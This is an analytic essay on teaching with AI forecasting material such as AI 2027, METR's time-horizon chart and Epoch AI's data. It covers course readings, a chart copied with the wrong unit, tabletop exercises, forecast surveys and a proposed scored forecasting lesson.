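Scenarios about AI have reached influential people. In a critical opinion piece, *Yet Another Piece of AI-Pilled Speculative Fiction Has Gone Dangerously Viral*, Pearl (2026) writes that the American vice president said he had read AI 2027, and that stocks dipped after Citrini Research published a story about mass white-collar unemployment. Neither example shows how much anyone's expectations changed. A reader may finish a scenario unconvinced, and investors may sell because they expect others to be frightened.

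The economist Robert Shiller worries that such stories can affect the economy even when they are wrong. According to Fortune (2026), he points to the downturn of 1957–58, which journalists called the "Automation Recession" and blamed on factory machines, although it later looked like an ordinary one. He sees a similar risk now, and cites reports that fear of AI is making a slow job market worse. Those reports can't separate the effect of the stories from the effects of layoffs and people's own experience with AI.

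In AI 2027, the public at first reacts little to AI with advanced hacking skills. Only 4% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem in the scenario's 2027 Gallup poll. The AI Futures Project defended this figure partly on the grounds that AI's most alarming abilities would stay secret, and partly because the poll's results change little even on issues that worry many people. After a whistleblower's leak later in the story, there is a public backlash and the share rises to about 20%.

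To test properly whether AI 2027 changes what readers expect, researchers would randomly assign people to read it, a story about slower progress, or something unrelated. They would ask each person for probabilities for several dates, since a single expected year can't show whether someone became more or less certain. They could also show some readers the authors' median dates beside the title to test whether this helps them understand how uncertain the date is. The researchers would need to ask again weeks later, when people may remember the story better than its warnings.

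*Anticipating AI* (Fossett, 2026), a registered randomised trial, may soon answer the related question of how beliefs about AI progress affect what people decide to learn. The trial was due to end in September 2026, and the researchers have kept its design confidential so that participants don't find out what it tests.

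## Use in courses, forecasting exercises and tabletop games

Teachers have assigned all three sites as reading, and some have built exercises using the sites' data. The evidence comes from syllabuses, student blogs and coursework that people chose to put online. It shows what classes did but rarely what students expected of AI before and after the classes.

### AI 2027 as a set text

Courses often pair AI 2027 with *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor's case for decades of slow adoption. Both were on the reading list for AI and Humanity, Evans's spring 2026 course at the University of Virginia. According to the course's *Reading for Tuesday, 20 January*, one team had to read both for a class that week and everyone else could choose one, so a student who chose AI 2027 heard the opposing case only in discussion.

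*Class 4*, a blog post about that discussion by students Hossain, Chen and colleagues, reports that most of the class found *AI as Normal Technology* more realistic than AI 2027. Students objected that the AI 2027 team had no geopolitical experience, that the decisions the story treats as "correct" would benefit large AI companies, and that the team had moved its dates. Even so, AI 2027 left many of them with "a feeling of fear and dread".

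Two of the class's reasons for doubt were weak. One was that the forecasters had moved their dates, but forecasters should do this when they get new evidence, and students who count it against them will learn not to revise their own forecasts. The other was that companies were still advertising jobs and internships in January 2026, but in the story AI doesn't take over all of OpenBrain's coding until March 2027.

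The first week of Boaz Barak's AI safety course at Harvard covered the same two texts and METR's paper on time horizons. In *CS 2881r AI Safety Week 1 Introduction*, Jay, Natalia and Atticus list the students' objections with replies. They answer the complaint that AI 2027 is too specific by saying that it is one possible future and "not necessarily the most likely one". This reply understates the scenario's ambition, since its writers tried to choose the most likely course for the main events. Another student thought the timeline too short because society adopts technology slowly. Atticus replied that the danger in the story requires only competition and AI use inside the labs. Kokotajlo himself answered a question about chip exports, an opportunity few classes can arrange. The students were also unusually committed. According to *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard’s first AI safety course*,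 274 people filled in an interest form, and applicants had to replicate a research result to get in.

The political scientist Henry Farrell planned a wider comparison for master's students in international policy. His draft syllabus, *The political economy of AI* (Programmable Mutter), assigns AI 2027 in the first week with three other texts, one of which treats AI models as cultural and social technologies. Comparing four accounts makes students less likely to assume that the truth lies halfway between two extremes. The syllabus is only a plan and doesn't show how the class went.

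The data science course described in *Lectures* (2026) uses Our World in Data's AI page as one of six readings for its opening lecture. The course schedule lists no exercise on the page's charts.

In its *AI Futurism Reading List*, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, asks fellows to enter their own settings in the AI Futures Model and share the resulting median forecast. They also compare the ECI with METR's time horizon and decide which is better to extrapolate. The two charts look much alike, so fellows have to read the documentation to decide. The list is less balanced on timelines, because Epoch AI's case for multi-decade timelines is optional reading.

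### A student's work on Epoch AI's data

Epoch AI has suggested student projects that use its database, such as extrapolating how well future language models will perform. In one completed project, *CPSC 573 Final Project*, Malik (2026) cleaned four of Epoch AI's files for a data analysis course at the University of Calgary. The largest file had 3,237 models and 57 columns.

Malik removed 15 duplicates and merged country entries such as "China,China" with "China", which reduced the number of different values from 369 to 211. Gaps in the data were a bigger problem, with training cost missing for 93% of the models, training time for 83% and training compute for 57%. Malik left these cells empty instead of filling them with estimates, so each analysis covers only the models with a value. This was sound because the models with missing values may differ from the rest.

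Other parts of the project show what a class could check next:

- **Possible double counting.** Malik added 83 models from the smaller files that seemed to be missing from the main one. The main file is supposed to contain every model, so many of the 83 were probably there already under slightly different names.
- **A partly built-in correlation.** On logarithmic scales, parameters and training compute had a correlation of 0.89, which Malik took as confirmation of known scaling relationships. But Epoch AI often calculates compute by multiplying parameters by training data, so the formula itself creates part of the correlation. Students could repeat the analysis using only figures that came from hardware or directly from developers.
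- **A misread label.** Malik describes frontier models as those that advanced capability, while Epoch AI selects them by training compute.

### METR's chart and its limits

METR's time horizon chart plots each AI model's time horizon against its release date. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?*, reprinted from the *New York Times*, describes researchers and investors studying the chart for signs that the AI boom is speeding up or fading.

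The article also shows how easy the chart is to misread. It presents the chart as showing how long AI agents can work before getting stuck, which confuses a task's difficulty with the AI's working time. It then says agents can complete the tasks "reliably", although the main chart uses a 50% success rate. The Harvard lecture also overstated reliability when it extended the trend by four years and concluded that AI would be "consistently finishing" software tasks that take people months.

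METR lists several other limits. The tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score them. AI does substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole. The human times come from skilled contractors who are new to the project, and an employee who knows the code would usually be faster. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean AI can do an experienced employee's full day of work. METR also doesn't test every important model. Its May 2026 update had no results for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, so a gap on the right of the chart may only mean that METR hasn't tested a model.

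The most serious problem for recent models is a shortage of tasks long enough that they often fail, which METR needs to find a 50% horizon. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) calls even its expanded set of tasks "nearly saturated". The fitted curve then depends on a handful of very long tasks and on choices in the analysis. When METR corrected a modelling mistake in March, recent models' horizons fell by up to 20% and those of earlier models changed less, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). Since May, the chart has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

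*I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives an example. The test set had only 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. The 95% confidence interval for its time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is about 12 times the bottom, or 3.6 doublings. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the uncertainty about this model equals 13 months of progress.

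The doubling time in METR's evaluation hardly changed when ErnestScribbler allowed for errors in the human times. Nathan Witkin, a researcher quoted in the *Times* article, was therefore too harsh on the long-run trend in calling the evaluation "a hair's breadth from being totally useless". But a class shouldn't use the newest points to decide which of two leading models is better.

### A copy with the wrong unit

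Several open teaching sites have rebuilt METR's chart. One of them, *METR Task Horizon Growth*, makes every horizon 60 times too long. Another page on the same site, *AI Doubling Rate*, has the correct values:

| Model | Faulty page | Correct page |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2.4 minutes | 2.4 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 322 minutes | 5.4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 8,239 minutes | 2.3 hours |

The values on the faulty page are in seconds but labeled as minutes. GPT-4's 322 seconds are 5.4 minutes, and GPT-5's 8,239 seconds are 2 hours and 17 minutes, which matches METR's figure. The error may have come from the introduction to the correct page, which describes the values as "in minutes" although the table below it mixes seconds, minutes and hours.

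A student who checked only the growth rate would not notice the mistake, because GPT-5's horizon is about 3,400 times GPT-2's in either unit and the doubling time is the same. On a logarithmic axis, the error moves the whole line up without changing its slope. But a factor of 60 is 5.9 doublings, so with a doubling time of seven months, the page shows AI almost three and a half years ahead of where it was.

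The page then converts GPT-5's supposed 137 hours into 5.7 days by dividing by 24, although people don't work around the clock. It projects a horizon of 915 days, or about 2.5 years, for January 2030. With the right unit, the same projection gives 366 hours, or about nine working weeks. The page also draws conclusions for teachers from the wrong figures, including that "current AI can handle tasks lasting days".

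The copy with the right units is out of date. It starts from a five-hour horizon in November 2025 and doubles it every seven months, reaching 40 hours in August 2027. The best models reached about that level, a working week, by November 2026, nine months earlier.

Another course site reuses this page, also under the title *AI Doubling Rate*, and adds a quiz. One question is about how often the horizon doubles, and the correct answer is "every 7 months", while "every 3 months" is wrong. Seven months is a fair average for the whole period. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found a doubling time of 196 days when it included models going back to GPT-2. But *METR time horizons now 10x/year* put recent growth at about ten times a year, which is a doubling every 3.6 months. A better question would name the period. The quiz also describes the 50% threshold as the chance of success on tasks "up to"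 the horizon, but the chance is 50% only at the horizon itself and is usually higher for shorter tasks.

Teachers who copy a chart can avoid most of these problems by writing the unit beside every value and the retrieval date beside the chart. They can also check one value against the original page, which would have exposed the wrong unit.

### The AI 2027 tabletop exercise

In the AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise, 8 to 14 people spend four hours acting out the development of advanced AI. The exercise starts in April 2027 of the scenario, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen a copy and is running it. AI is already speeding up research on both sides.

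The AI Futures Project starts there because it considers the later events much harder to predict. It thinks major government intervention is unlikely before a company automates research engineering. It also expects that AI companies' security will remain too weak to stop China and that the race will tighten. It expects major governments to consider extreme measures after April 2027.

The game starts after the coder exists, the theft has succeeded and two countries lead the race, so players can't learn from it whether that starting point is likely. The AI Futures Project reports that most of its more than 30 games ended with superintelligence, that all included cyberattacks and that a few led to a world war. Those results show what players did from that starting point. A student who thinks the coder has a 40% chance of existing by some date, and the theft a 50% chance of succeeding if it does,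 should give the starting point a 20% chance. Having players write down these estimates before the game would make them less likely to treat the premise as a prediction.

The players aren't typical either. They have included AI company researchers, congressional staff and journalists. A writer for Understanding AI joined a game that Kokotajlo ran at a conference in Berkeley, where many attendees already expected human-level AI soon.

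Other organisers use different premises. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France based on the International AI Safety Report. Groups of 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members in an AI emergency. Georgia Tech's *Faculty, Students Pilot AI Crisis Simulation* reports on a half-day version for university staff, with a possible biological attack and a stream of invented press releases.

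The evidence that such games teach people comes mainly from those who run and play them. The AI Futures Project says many participants found its exercise helpful. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues drew on facilitators' experiences to study a similar game, Intelligence Rising. Neither source shows whether players' forecasts became more accurate.

### Public forecasting surveys

Learners can also practise on questions with answers that arrive within a year. In late 2024 and early 2025, a publication called AI Digest asked the public to forecast AI at the end of 2025, and 421 people took part. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the outcomes:

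| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
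| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasters were fairly accurate on benchmarks, much too low on revenue and much too high on public concern. Part of the revenue error came from the survey, which used an August figure for OpenAI and gave current revenue as $4.7 billion, when the total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But even threefold annual growth from the correct starting point would have given only $19 billion. Some forecasters also predicted RE-Bench scores above 1.82, roughly the highest score possible, probably because they hadn't read the documentation.

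Half the participants expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030. The AI Futures Project notes that the accuracy of their benchmark forecasts would "naively" suggest that the world is on track for this. But participants who gave later dates forecast the benchmarks just as well, which is a good reason not to draw that conclusion. Someone can expect high benchmark scores and still doubt that they will lead quickly to human-level AI.

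The next survey covered benchmarks, revenue, coding uplift and public opinion in 2026. Anyone could take it, and respondents could skip questions. The AI Futures Project announced it on 17 January and closed it on 25 January. Some of its questions can't be scored until the year ends.

### Todd's scoring of 18 months of forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compares forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened. He concludes that the general public and superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions) underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts did better but still underestimated it.

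The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. He had estimated a 7% chance by December 2027.

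He was also candid about his other forecasts. He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September. Of his five formal forecasts, three were within his ranges or on course to be, and two were far too low. If these were 80% ranges and the questions were independent, a calibrated forecaster would get three or fewer right about a quarter of the time. So his record doesn't show that his ranges were generally too narrow, though both misses were underestimates.

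Todd explains two of his mistakes in enough detail to teach from. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged percentage scores on benchmarks. Going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a low score can be followed soon by a rapid rise.

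Teaching students simply to expect everything sooner would be a mistake. Todd thinks company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, but by his own rule, what they predicted would happen within six months took six to 18 months. AI 2027 also predicted faster progress overall than occurred, although Anthropic's annualized revenue in September 2026 was about $65 billion, far above the $38 billion in the scenario for its leading company. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

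### One lesson from start to finish

A teacher could combine these exercises in a lesson where students forecast the highest ECI score on Epoch AI's site on 1 May 2027. The ECI suits this better than METR's time horizon, which has become unreliable for the best models. The class should agree on the scoring rule first, including which page to use and who will download the data that day. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster found that a prediction about AI getting a paper into a top mathematics journal was harder to judge than she had assumed.

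Students first make a forecast without seeing the chart, told only that the record was 162.5 in June 2026. Each writes a median and an 80% range, leaving a one in ten chance that the result falls above the range and a one in ten chance that it falls below. For example, a student might write 168, with a range of 165 to 172. Nobody seems to have tested whether this step improves forecasts of AI, but without it the class can't tell how the chart changed students' forecasts. Students should type their numbers, since people in Grace and Young's poll often changed their answers when they used a slider.

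**Inspect the chart.** Students find the start date, the models included and the meaning of the shaded band. They then extend the trend by hand. The line stood at 164.5 in mid-August 2026 and rises 14 points a year, so eight and a half months later it reaches:

164.5 + 14 × 8.5 ÷ 12 ≈ 174

This step has the best evidence, although that evidence comes from epidemic charts. In the Vilnius experiment, students read a logarithmic chart much better after a short explanation and with more labels on the axis. The ECI has a linear axis, so a class that wants to practise reading logarithmic charts should add a chart of training compute.

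**Reading a rival view.** The text has to address the question students are forecasting. *AI as Normal Technology* is mainly about how slowly society adopts AI, so it gives students little reason to change a forecast of benchmark scores. The AI Futures Project's November 2026 update, which forecasts accelerating progress, and Tadepalli's reply to it would be a better pair for that question. There is little evidence for this step, since only 40 people in Grace and Young's poll read counterarguments.

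**Revise.** Students write a new median and range after the chart and again after the reading, with one sentence explaining each change. A student might end at 173, with a range of 168 to 180. Asking twice helps to separate the effect of the chart from that of the text. Comparing each student's own forecasts is also more reliable than comparing one year's class with the next. Björkegren's *The institutions AI will need* reports that about half of the students in a Columbia University course on AI were sceptics one year, and almost none were the next. AI had changed in between, so the course may not have caused the difference. The studies of belief change show that people sometimes revise their forecasts after reading or listening, but not that the new forecasts are better.

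**Score.** On 1 May, each student takes the width of the range and adds ten points for every point by which the result fell outside it. A lower score is better. The rule rewards narrow ranges but penalises false confidence, and the multiplier of ten is the right one for an 80% range. If the result is 175:

- first forecast: 7 + 10 × 3 = 37
- revised forecast: 12 + 0 = 12

If the result is 170, the first forecast wins by 7 to 12. One question therefore can't show whether a student has improved. Thirty students' answers to it aren't thirty independent tests either, because one surprise affects them all. Ten different questions would be a reasonable minimum. Even then, a student whose 80% ranges are perfectly calibrated has about a 12% chance that six or fewer of the ten will contain the correct answer.

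The evidence that scoring helps people forecast AI is mostly personal testimony. Todd says his forecasts became more accurate after he corrected his two mistakes at the end of 2025. A class could test this by scoring its forecasts on one set of questions and then answering a second set.
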